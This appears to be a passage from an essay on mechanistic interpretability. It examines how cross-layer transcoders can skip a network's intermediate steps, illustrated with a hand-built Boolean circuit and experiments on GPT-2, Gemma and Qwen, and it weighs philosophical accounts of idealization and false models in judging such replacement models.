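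A chain of amplification is an intermediate case. If each Copenhagen feature helps activate the next, breaking a link weakens the later features, even though they all carry the same information. A CLT that merges the features preserves that information but mispredicts the effect of breaking a link.

### Why training favours the shortcut

Training rewards a CLT for reproducing the MLP outputs with few active features, and the shortcut uses fewer. We can calculate the saving for the chain at $x = 1$. A CLT with one feature per step has a feature that writes a vector of length 1 to $m$ and another that writes a vector of length 2 to $y$. The shortcut has one feature that writes both. The penalty joins its output directions into one long vector, whose length is $\sqrt{1^2 + 2^2}$, or about 2.24. Leaving out the overall factor $\lambda$, the penalties are:

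| | $c = 1$ | $c = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Two features, one for each step | 1.73 | 0.30 |
| One feature, output directions joined | 0.98 | 0.22 |
| One feature, lengths added separately | 1.00 | 0.29 |

The shortcut incurs a smaller penalty at either value of $c$. Writing to more layers increases the penalty slowly, since concatenating $N$ output directions of equal norm gives a vector with only $\sqrt{N}$ times that norm. *Cross-Layer TopK* allows a fixed number of active features and has no such penalty, so additional output directions add nothing to it.

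A CLT can use a large lookup table as a shortcut and incur only a small penalty if each input activates one or two entries, because the penalty depends on how many features are active at once. A shallow system usually needs many more units than a deep one to compute a complicated function, but a CLT has a very large number of features to draw on. The need for more units therefore may not push training toward the real intermediate steps.

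### A Boolean circuit with a known answer

A team working partly through the autumn 2025 round of SPAR, a mentoring programme for AI safety research, tested this on a network they had built by hand. It takes four inputs, each 1 or −1, and computes

$$(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d)$$

XOR is true when its two inputs differ, so the whole expression is true when $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ differs from $d$. The network has two MLP layers and no attention. Its first layer computes

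$$e = \text{ReLU}(a - b - 1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b - a - 1)$$
$$g = \text{ReLU}(c - d - 1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d - c - 1)$$

and its second layer has a single neuron:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1)$$

If $a$ is 1 and $b$ is −1, then $e$ is 1 and $f$ is 0. If $c$ and $d$ also differ, one of $g$ and $h$ is 1, so the sum is 2 and $i$ is 1. If either pair matches, the sum is at most 1 and $i$ is 0. All nine values have separate places in the residual stream, so the researchers could cut any connection without disturbing the others.

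A CLT with 32 features per layer was trained on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it reconstructed both layers perfectly using an average of about one active feature per layer. About two features were active in the first layer and none in the second, so the CLT had no feature for the step that the network's second layer performs.

Only eight of the CLT's features ever activated, and together they formed a lookup table. Four each detected one of the four inputs that make the expression true, and wrote the correct intermediate and final values directly. The other four each detected a case in which one XOR was false and cancelled the corresponding values. Per-layer transcoders also reconstructed everything perfectly, but their second-layer features read only $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, as the network does.

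The CLT and the network respond differently to an intervention. On the input (1, −1, 1, −1), $e$, $g$ and $i$ are all 1. If we set $e$ to 0 before the second layer reads it, the network's $i$ falls to 0, but the CLT's $i$ stays at 1 because the CLT has already determined it from the original inputs.

Because the researchers chose the true mechanism, they can identify a false one with certainty. Their experiment also makes a lookup table unusually easy, since the table only has to cover 16 inputs. Natural language has far too many possible inputs for a complete table, so a CLT might have to preserve more of the intermediate steps.

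### Does it matter if the outputs agree?

In the discussion of the study, one reader argued that a false circuit matters only if it leads to false predictions about unfamiliar inputs. The reader suggested trying values other than 1 and −1, and expected the CLT to fail on them. One of the researchers replied that two methods of multiplication can agree on every pair of numbers and still be different methods, so even perfect agreement on unfamiliar inputs would not show that the circuit is right.

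The Boolean network supports this reply more strongly than the multiplication example does, because we can write down a shortcut that passes much of the proposed test. It consists of four ReLU units in the first layer, one for each combination of signs:

$$\text{ReLU}\big(\pm(a - b) \pm (c - d) - 3\big)$$

These units sum to $i$ whenever all four inputs lie between −1 and 1. For example, with inputs 0.8, −0.9, 1 and −1, the network has $e = 0.7$ and $g = 1$, so $i = 0.7$. The unit with two plus signs gives 1.7 + 2 − 3, which is also 0.7, and the others give 0. The trained CLT may not have learned these exact units, but a CLT that had would match the network on infinitely many inputs outside its training set.

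It would still fail when we set $e$ to 0. It would also fail on inputs far enough outside the range. For example, if $a$ is 3 and the other inputs are 0, the network gives $i = 1$ and the four units give 0.

The reader and the researcher disagree less than it seems, because an intervention also puts the network in an unfamiliar state, where the wrong mechanism leads to a wrong prediction about the output. They still disagree about which states are worth predicting. A shortcut is safe for predicting answers to ordinary prompts, but not for finding out whether a model calculates an answer or looks it up, since the shortcut may replace a calculation with a lookup.

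### Signs of skipping in language models

Nobody has a complete list of the true steps in a language model's computation, so the evidence from language models is indirect. The SPAR team trained CLTs and per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small with otherwise matching setups. The first CLT layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while the per-layer transcoders had similar numbers across layers. We would expect this if early CLT features take over work from later layers, but they would also do that when merging harmless duplicates.

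The pattern is less extreme in a larger model. *Cross-Layer TopK* describes CLTs for the 36-layer Qwen3-8B, trained with an average of 10 active features per layer. When training could distribute these features freely across layers, layer 3 averaged 13.8 and layer 36 only 0.9. The middle layers, which were hardest to reconstruct, received the most. Like the SPAR team, the paper attributes the extra features in early layers to how little it takes for them to write to all later layers. Free distribution improved reconstruction and completeness, but neither measure would reveal a skipped step.

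On Gemma 2 2B, the SPAR team calculated how much each layer's features contributed directly to the top prediction on several dozen prompts. Nearly all of the CLT's contributions came from the first two layers, while the per-layer transcoders' contributions built up fairly evenly across layers. The comparison is not well controlled, because the team used existing transcoders from different sources. It also assigns all of a feature's effects to the layer the feature reads from, so even harmless merging shifts contributions towards early layers.

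Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the features of two open CLTs, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, with the neurons of the original models. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron in the network, with correlations from −0.59 to −0.93. They suggest that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful, and call the investigation preliminary. However, a feature that correctly merges neurons from several layers may also not resemble any one of them.

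The per-layer transcoders and the CLT differ most specifically on a phrase from the MIT software licence, "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", which Gemma 2 2B completes with "sell". The per-layer transcoders show features for words about selling, and features that respond to lists of present-tense verbs and promote more such verbs. These features suggest that the model combines general grammar with some memorized detail. The CLT's graph connects the output mostly to features for individual tokens in the first two layers, which suggests pure memorization.

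The SPAR team then tested the verb features on other text. The features fired at the expected place in 11 of 20 new prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and in none of 20 control prompts. Reversing them at moderate strength changed "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on a licence the team had made up. The team found nothing corresponding to these features in the CLT's graph.

This is evidence that the model is sensitive to something general that the CLT omits, but it doesn't settle whether the model normally uses that information to complete the licence. The researchers acknowledge that the CLT could be accurate for this passage, and that the intermediate structure could be an artifact of the per-layer transcoders.

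### Changing the training

The SPAR team prefers to fix this by adding up the lengths of a feature's output directions instead of joining them into one vector. The shortcut for $x$, $m$ and $y$ then has a length of 3 instead of 2.24. But this nearly removes the shortcut's advantage only when $c$ is small, as the last row of the table shows. At $c = 1$, tanh has levelled off, and the penalty is still 1.00 with the shortcut and 1.73 without it. That may be why a reader who tried the change on CLTs for Qwen 3 models informally reported little difference in how active features were distributed across layers. The change also made the penalty harder to calibrate.

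Another proposal is to let features write only to the next few layers. In an 80-layer model, a limit of five would reduce the number of layer-to-layer decoder matrices from 3,240 to about 400, so training would take much less compute. The limit would prevent shortcuts across many layers, but not those in the chain and the Boolean network, where the skipped step is in the next layer. The team has not tested this proposal.

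Shabalin and Piotrowski changed the starting weights instead of the penalty. They set each feature's input direction to a slightly noisy copy of a neuron's, then trained the transcoder as usual. After training, 92% of the features still had input directions similar to a neuron's, compared with 11% after a random start. Training also reached the same loss faster. Ordinary training can evidently produce very different sets of features, depending partly on the starting weights. They did not measure whether the transcoder responds correctly to interventions, and resemblance to neurons is not yet evidence that it does.

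A remedy with clearer results comes from Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, who studied how training a model to reason at length had changed it. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version trained on the reasoning of the larger model DeepSeek-R1. Their transcoders, called adapters, do not replace whole MLPs. Each runs alongside an MLP from the original model and supplies the difference that the reasoning training made:

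$$\text{MLP}_{\text{base}}(x) + T(x) \approx \text{MLP}_{\text{target}}(x)$$

Hu and colleagues penalize errors in the residual stream and the final predictions, and they also use a bridging loss. They run the reasoning model up to some layer, pass its residual stream to the remaining layers of the replacement, and measure how far the predictions diverge from the reasoning model's. They also run the replacement first and finish with the reasoning model. With 28 layers, there are about 268 million ($2^{28}$) ways to combine layers from the two models. The bridging loss covers only the combinations that switch models once, and to save computation they choose one switching point at random in each training step.

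Without the bridging loss, the error in the residual stream remained very low, but predictions diverged substantially more in models that combined original and replacement layers. The effect was greatest when the adapters replaced the last layers. The small remaining errors must have affected the predictions more than their size suggested. With the bridging loss, every partial replacement tested diverged less than the full one. The researchers interpret this as a sign that later adapter layers do not simply compensate for mistakes in earlier ones.

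The adapters had an easier task than ordinary transcoders because the original MLPs still performed most of the computation. They needed 0.1 to 10 active features per token and layer, while ordinary transcoders typically need 20 to 200. The bridging loss also cannot detect a shortcut that computes every value correctly. In the chain, a combined model gives $y = 2$ at $x = 1$ regardless of which system supplies each layer.

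Jacobian matching could detect that shortcut, since the network's second layer has a slope of 2 with respect to $m$ and the CLT's has a slope of 0. But it would also penalize harmless merging. When two layers each read $x$ and add it to $y$, a single first-layer feature can correctly represent both, yet the CLT's second layer again has a slope of 0, while the network's has a slope of 1. Olah tried the method only on single-layer transcoders, where this conflict does not arise. The SPAR team suspects that current CLTs may be fundamentally unable to both merge duplicates and preserve intermediate steps.

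## Whether a false replacement model can give understanding

The SPAR team's CLT computed every output of the Boolean circuit correctly but used different steps from the circuit's. Physicists and biologists also use false models, such as gases whose particles never interact and populations of infinite size. Philosophers of science broadly agree that such models help us understand the world, so a falsehood in a replacement model isn't enough reason to reject it. We need to know what makes a falsehood acceptable, and philosophers disagree about that.

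### Why scientists accept falsehoods

Michael Strevens holds that an idealization may distort only factors that make no difference to the event a scientist is explaining. To find these factors, the scientist removes causes from her model as long as the rest of the model still entails the event. The causes she can't remove are the difference-makers. When she gives one of the other causes an obviously false value, such as zero, she tells readers that it doesn't matter.

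The ideal gas law does this with the interactions between particles. A more exact equation, the virial equation, has the form

$$\frac{PV}{nRT} = 1 + B\,\frac{n}{V} + C\,\frac{n^2}{V^2} + \dots$$

where $B$ and $C$ depend on the temperature and account for the interactions. The ideal gas law keeps only the 1. Suppose $B$ is −0.1 litres per mole. If one mole of gas fills 25 litres, the first correction is −0.004, or 0.4%, and a physicist can ignore it when she explains why a balloon swells as it rises. If she compresses the gas into one litre, the correction grows to 10%, and the interactions may now make a difference.

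Angela Potochnik permits more distortion. In her view, most systems contain far too many causes for one model, so a scientist picks a causal pattern and may distort even real difference-makers to make that pattern visible. Her example is the vampire bat, which sometimes feeds blood to a neighbour that has failed to find any. Biologists explain this with a game in which bats meet repeatedly and do better in the long run by helping those that help them. The model assumes that bats meet only in pairs, reproduce asexually and belong to an infinite population. Sexual reproduction does affect how a trait spreads, but including it would make the benefit of helping harder to see.

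Catherine Elgin holds that a false model can exemplify a real feature, as a paint chip exemplifies its colour. In *SIDEs*, Sullivan (2024) gives the London Tube map as an everyday idealization, because its neat lines misrepresent the paths of the tunnels. On Elgin's account, the map can still exemplify the order of the stations, which it shares with the railway, but not the distances between them.

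Others reply that the falsehood itself contributes nothing to understanding. On this factive view, understanding consists of truths, and a false model is only a convenient way to find them. The gas law helps a student learn that interactions between particles hardly affect the pressure of a thin gas. Sullivan and Kareem Khalifa pointed out in 2019 that physicists can learn the same thing from the virial equation, whose extra terms become vanishingly small, without assuming that there are no interactions. A factivist would ask a researcher who has learned something from a replacement model to restate it as a true claim about the underlying model.

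### Fleisher's defence of approximate explanations

In 2022, the philosopher Will Fleisher applied these ideas to AI to defend methods that explain a neural network's decision by building a second, simpler model. His main example is LIME. It makes many slightly altered copies of an input, records the network's output for each, and fits a linear equation to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original.

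Suppose a lender's network scores applicants by multiplying a rating for income by a rating for savings. An applicant with ratings of 2 and 3 gets a score of 6. Near this applicant, LIME would find roughly

$$3 \times \text{income} + 2 \times \text{savings} - 6$$

which also gives 6. For ratings of 2.1 and 3.1, the network gives 6.51 and the equation 6.5. But the equation adds where the network multiplies, and for two ratings of zero it gives −6 instead of 0.

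Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that explanations of this kind "must be wrong", and other critics call them rationalizations. Fleisher reconstructs the charge as follows:

1. The explanation model computes a different function from the network.
2. Its outputs don't always match the network's.
3. A model with both faults probably gives no significant understanding.
4. Therefore, these explanations give no significant understanding.

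Fleisher accepts the first two premises but rejects the third, because the ideal gas law has both faults and still helps students understand gases. He also lists benefits that LIME shares with good scientific idealizations. Its equation is simple, it gives unimportant inputs a weight of zero, and it focuses on a pattern that people care about, such as which small changes would have altered a decision. In one case, LIME revealed that a network for telling wolves from huskies relied on the snow in the background. This was true and worth knowing, although the network was not linear.

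He concedes that a plain mistake can also make a model simple, so these benefits are only evidence of a good idealization, and the model must also predict well. He acknowledges that existing methods sometimes disagree about which inputs mattered.

His general point also applies to transcoders. A transcoder computes a different function from the MLP and reproduces its outputs imperfectly, but that doesn't rule out learning from it.

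The rest of the defence applies less well to circuit tracing, which has a different aim. People use LIME to find out which inputs mattered, so it matters little that the equation adds. If the lender wanted to know whether its network adds or multiplies, the equation would give the wrong answer. Questions about how a network computes are central to mechanistic interpretability, which *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) characterizes by its search for the mechanisms by which a model works.

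LIME also has an advantage over the local replacement model. It fits its equation to the network's responses to altered inputs, so its weights estimate those responses, whereas transcoders are trained only on undisturbed runs. For the network that computes $3x$, LIME would have found the correct slope of 3, unlike substitute A.

Fleisher treats deliberate misrepresentation as a further sign of a successful idealization. Researchers do freeze attention deliberately, but nobody decides that a CLT should skip a step in the original model's computation. However, researchers can test a proposed mechanism directly inside the network, which LIME was not designed to do.

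### Sullivan's test for deceptive explanations

Sullivan thinks Fleisher shows what such methods are meant to achieve, but not whether they achieve it. She compares the gas law with a Dutch government model of nitrogen pollution from 2021. To save computation, the model treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms could travel much farther. As a result, the model overestimated farms' share of the pollution, and the modellers later removed the simplification.

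Her framework, SIDEs, separates successful idealizations from deceptive explanations. It has these parts:

- The purpose is what the explanation is for, such as understanding a decision or helping an applicant reverse it.
- The idealization practice is the general method of simplifying and its justification. Sullivan's working example is Strevens's minimalism.
- The ideals are the norms of that practice. For minimalism, these are simplicity and isolating the difference-makers.
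- The rules turn the ideals into tests.
- The user-facing explanation is what people actually receive, and it should make its purpose and limits clear.

An idealization fails if it falls short on any of these or if they don't fit together. For example, a rule that measures understanding is the wrong test for an explanation meant to help an applicant get a loan.

Sullivan suggests three possible rules for minimalism. Let $b$ be the network and $e$ the explanation model. The rule she calls "map" requires them to agree on every input:

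$$b(x) = e(x) \quad \text{for all } x$$

The "elimination" rule requires that removing inputs which the explanation treats as irrelevant leave the network's decision unchanged:

$$b(X - Y) = b(X) \quad \text{for all } Y \subset I_e$$

Here $X$ is the full set of inputs and $I_e$ is the supposedly irrelevant part. The "prob" rule relaxes either condition by requiring only that it hold with probability above a threshold $t$.

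Sullivan concludes that the leading methods often fail if minimalism is their aim. In one comparison, the best of them agreed with the network only about 85% of the time. Other researchers built networks for which LIME and a related method, SHAP, hid the most important feature. Counterfactual explanations, which tell an applicant what change would have reversed the decision, can fail by giving useful advice without explaining the decision. "Pay down your debt" may be good advice even if the network relied mainly on the applicant's gender, but it would be a deceptive explanation of the decision.

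Applying SIDEs to replacement models is difficult because researchers disagree about what the models are for. The forum post *the endgame for mechanistic interpretability* contrasts two positions. Neel Nanda wants researchers to judge progress by empirical feedback on real models, even when their understanding is partial. Leo Gao wants circuits that are necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. A replacement model could be good enough for Nanda's purpose but not for Gao's.

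The rules also need changes. The global replacement model fails "map", since its top token matched the original model's on only half of the test prompts, and it would fail "prob" with a threshold of 0.8. The local replacement model passes "map" on its own prompt, but the error terms guarantee this, so passing is uninformative.

The currency example shows why researchers have to apply "elimination" to internal values as well as inputs. On the Copenhagen prompt, the CLT matches the network, and removing irrelevant inputs changes nothing. But the CLT treats the Denmark entry between the layers as irrelevant to krone. Resetting that entry in the network lowers krone from 6 to 0, so the CLT fails when elimination is applied to internal values.

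Sullivan knew of no experiment that captures "elimination" for the methods she examined. For circuit tracing, researchers could switch off everything in the underlying model that a graph treats as irrelevant and check whether the model still gives the same answer. This test would be less demanding than Geiger and colleagues' condition for causal abstraction, which compares the results of every intervention that the translation covers. For example, a graph that gave a relevant feature twice its true influence could pass the "elimination" test.

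### Concepts that researchers supply

Philosophical criticism of circuit tracing itself is still scarce. Besides Šekrst and Geld, whose comparison with model organisms came up earlier, Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026) use circuit tracing as their main case study in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*. They argue that attribution graphs become intelligible only because people group the features and name the groups. Their term for these human categories is "ontological scaffolds". Relying on them risks what the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith calls an inscription error, in which researchers impose an assumption on a system and later mistake it for a discovery. For example, someone who names a group of features "Texas" might then report having found that the model represents Texas.

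This is a fair warning about labels. Ameisen and colleagues, for example, at first misread the addition feature. It is a weaker objection to interventions. In the Dallas experiment, the researchers' names for the features could not have caused Haiku to switch from "Austin" to "Sacramento".

Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, tested labels on a larger scale. They grouped the features of a public CLT for Gemma-2-2B by how they responded to a small set of prompts about particular concepts. In 44,596 interventions that swapped one entity for another, the labelled groups did better than random groups and groups matched for influence. The labels therefore contain information about the effects of changing a group. That could be true even if the CLT skips steps in the network's computation, so the result doesn't establish that the network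 normally computes with these groups.

Pafla and colleagues also think an explanation should give people something to act on. They imagine a clinic that adds up points to decide which patients with chest pain to fast-track. If a blood test comes back positive, a nurse changes one entry and the score rises by exactly 1. They say circuit tracing doesn't permit counterfactual inspection, but this overlooks its interventions. They are right that it isn't a routine tool for a nurse, but that is not an objection to using it for research.

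### Four falsehoods and the questions they spoil

Replacement models involve at least four false assumptions that these accounts might excuse. Each is harmless for some questions and ruins the answer to others:

| False assumption about the underlying model | Question it leaves unharmed | Question it spoils |
|---|---|---|
| The untraced part of each MLP output is constant | How much of this answer has the graph traced? | What in the scrambled malware request triggered the refusal? |
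| Attention patterns are fixed | Did Haiku copy "Sally" from earlier in the text? | Why did it copy that word and not another? |
| Its layers behave as they do in the global replacement model, where errors accumulate | Could a network make many of these predictions with these features in place of its MLPs? | What will the underlying model answer to a new prompt? |
| Information about Copenhagen reaches "krone" without passing through Denmark | Does mentioning Copenhagen raise "krone"? | Does the model work out the country on the way? |

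Whether Strevens would accept a constant error term depends on what we want to explain. When $x$ doubled from 1 to 2, the network's output rose from 3 to 6, but substitute A's rose only to 5. If any output above 4 produces a different answer, both systems give that answer, and the constant does no harm. If the output must exceed 5.5, only the network gives that answer. Potochnik could accept substitute A even then, if the researcher is interested only in the pattern that the output rises with $x$. Neither Strevens nor Potochnik would have reason to accept substitute B, whose output doesn't depend on $x$.

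The accounts disagree most about frozen attention. Kamath and colleagues changed Haiku's answer by altering how selected heads computed their attention scores, so the formation of the attention pattern is a difference-maker. Strevens would let a researcher leave this process out of an explanation but not distort it. Potochnik could allow the distortion because attention matters so much that its changes would obscure the linear effects of one feature on another. Biologists ignore sexual reproduction in bats for the same kind of reason.

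Frozen attention can also mislead readers who are used to idealizations of Strevens's kind, such as the gas law, where a zero means that a factor doesn't matter. A missing edge in an attribution graph may mean only that the method can't detect the effect, as Ameisen and colleagues suspect of "National" in the acronym example. Sullivan's requirement for user-facing explanations applies here, so the graph needs a warning.

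Accumulated error hardly counts as an idealization by Fleisher's signs. Having few active features makes the global replacement model simpler, but its compounding errors don't simplify anything or bring out a pattern. The model can still show what is possible. If it predicts the right word on half of the test prompts despite its errors, a network can evidently predict that well with these features.

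Elgin's account is the easiest to apply to the rerouted path. "Krone" depends on Copenhagen in both the CLT and the network, so the CLT can exemplify that dependence. It can't exemplify the network's route, because it takes a different one. Potochnik could likewise count the dependence as a causal pattern that holds in both systems. A factivist would keep the claim that Copenhagen raises "krone" and discard the rest of the CLT. Elgin, Potochnik and the factivist would give different reasons for using the CLT, but none of them could use it to show that the network bypasses Denmark.

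### Would better training remove the falsehoods?

A defender of replacement models could avoid these disputes by treating the falsehoods as temporary. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) discusses a similar view, that the field's failures belong to particular methods and that better methods will fix them. For transcoders, the argument would be:

1. Researchers accept these falsehoods only because they can't yet train accurate enough transcoders.
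2. Better training will make reconstruction more accurate.
3. More accurate reconstruction brings a more faithful mechanism.
4. Therefore, the falsehoods are harmless Galilean idealizations that better training will remove.

We can reasonably expect more accurate reconstruction, since larger CLTs already have lower errors, but some of the replacement model's falsehoods have other causes. Researchers freeze attention to make the effects of features linear, and they would still have to do so with perfect transcoders. They also accept some reconstruction error, which they could avoid by keeping the original MLPs, in exchange for sparsity.

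Sparsity is closer to minimalist idealization, which scientists may keep permanently. Sullivan explains that the gas law remains useful even though physicists can correct it, because it separates what matters from what doesn't. Anyone who defends sparsity this way has to show that what the transcoder leaves out makes no difference now, and can't appeal to future corrections.

More accurate reconstruction would reduce both error terms and accumulated error. If a transcoder reproduced every MLP output exactly on ordinary text, the error terms would be zero on that text, and the global replacement model would give the same outputs as the underlying model. Replacement models could still mispredict the effects of an intervention, because an intervention puts the network in a state that ordinary text might never produce.

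Accuracy does not reliably prevent rerouting. In the Boolean circuit, the CLT skipped a step despite its perfect reconstruction. The evidence from language models is less conclusive, but larger CLTs were slightly worse at predicting responses to interventions despite their lower errors.

The defender can reply that these tests measure accuracy on too few inputs. Suppose a per-layer transcoder matched its MLP for every possible vector $x$, and not just for those that occur in ordinary text. Then for any change $\delta$ to the residual stream,

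$$\text{TC}(x + \delta) = \text{MLP}(x + \delta)$$

and no intervention on the stream could tell them apart. A CLT would also have to give up its shortcuts to pass such a test. In the currency example, it would have to predict 0 for krone whenever someone reset Denmark to 0, whatever the value of Copenhagen.

This reply keeps the premise true by changing what "accurate" means. The usual training loss measures errors only on ordinary text. Even a transcoder that matched its MLP's output on every input could divide the computation inside the layer into features that the network doesn't use.

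Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, make a more general argument of this kind. They discuss networks that scientists train to predict natural phenomena and then examine to learn about those phenomena. A scientist can check that the network predicts reliably and that her explanation describes the network faithfully. Neither check tests whether the network works as the phenomenon does, so even perfect reliability and faithfulness would not show that her explanation is true of the phenomenon.

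The same argument applies here, with the MLPs as the phenomenon and the transcoder as the network. Low reconstruction error shows that the transcoder predicts the MLPs' outputs, and a correct attribution graph describes the replacement model. The researcher then has what philosophers call a how-possibly explanation, an account of how the underlying model could have produced its answer. She needs evidence beyond the reconstruction error and the graph to show how it actually did. Oh and Jin mention interventions on the phenomenon as one source of such evidence, and interpretability researchers can intervene far more easily than most scientists can.

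It is also unclear what a fully corrected replacement would look like. Sommerfeld could correct Bohr's model of the atom because he could draw on the theory of relativity. Interpretability researchers don't yet agree on the units of a correct description. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds that they use "feature" for individual neurons, directions in activation space, learned dictionary elements and the nodes of circuits. Changing a transcoder to match one of these more closely might make it match another less well.

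Even if better training one day removes every falsehood from replacement models, those falsehoods could mislead people until then. The Dutch modellers eventually dropped their 5-kilometre limit, but while it was in the model, it misled anyone who used the results to compare roads with farms.
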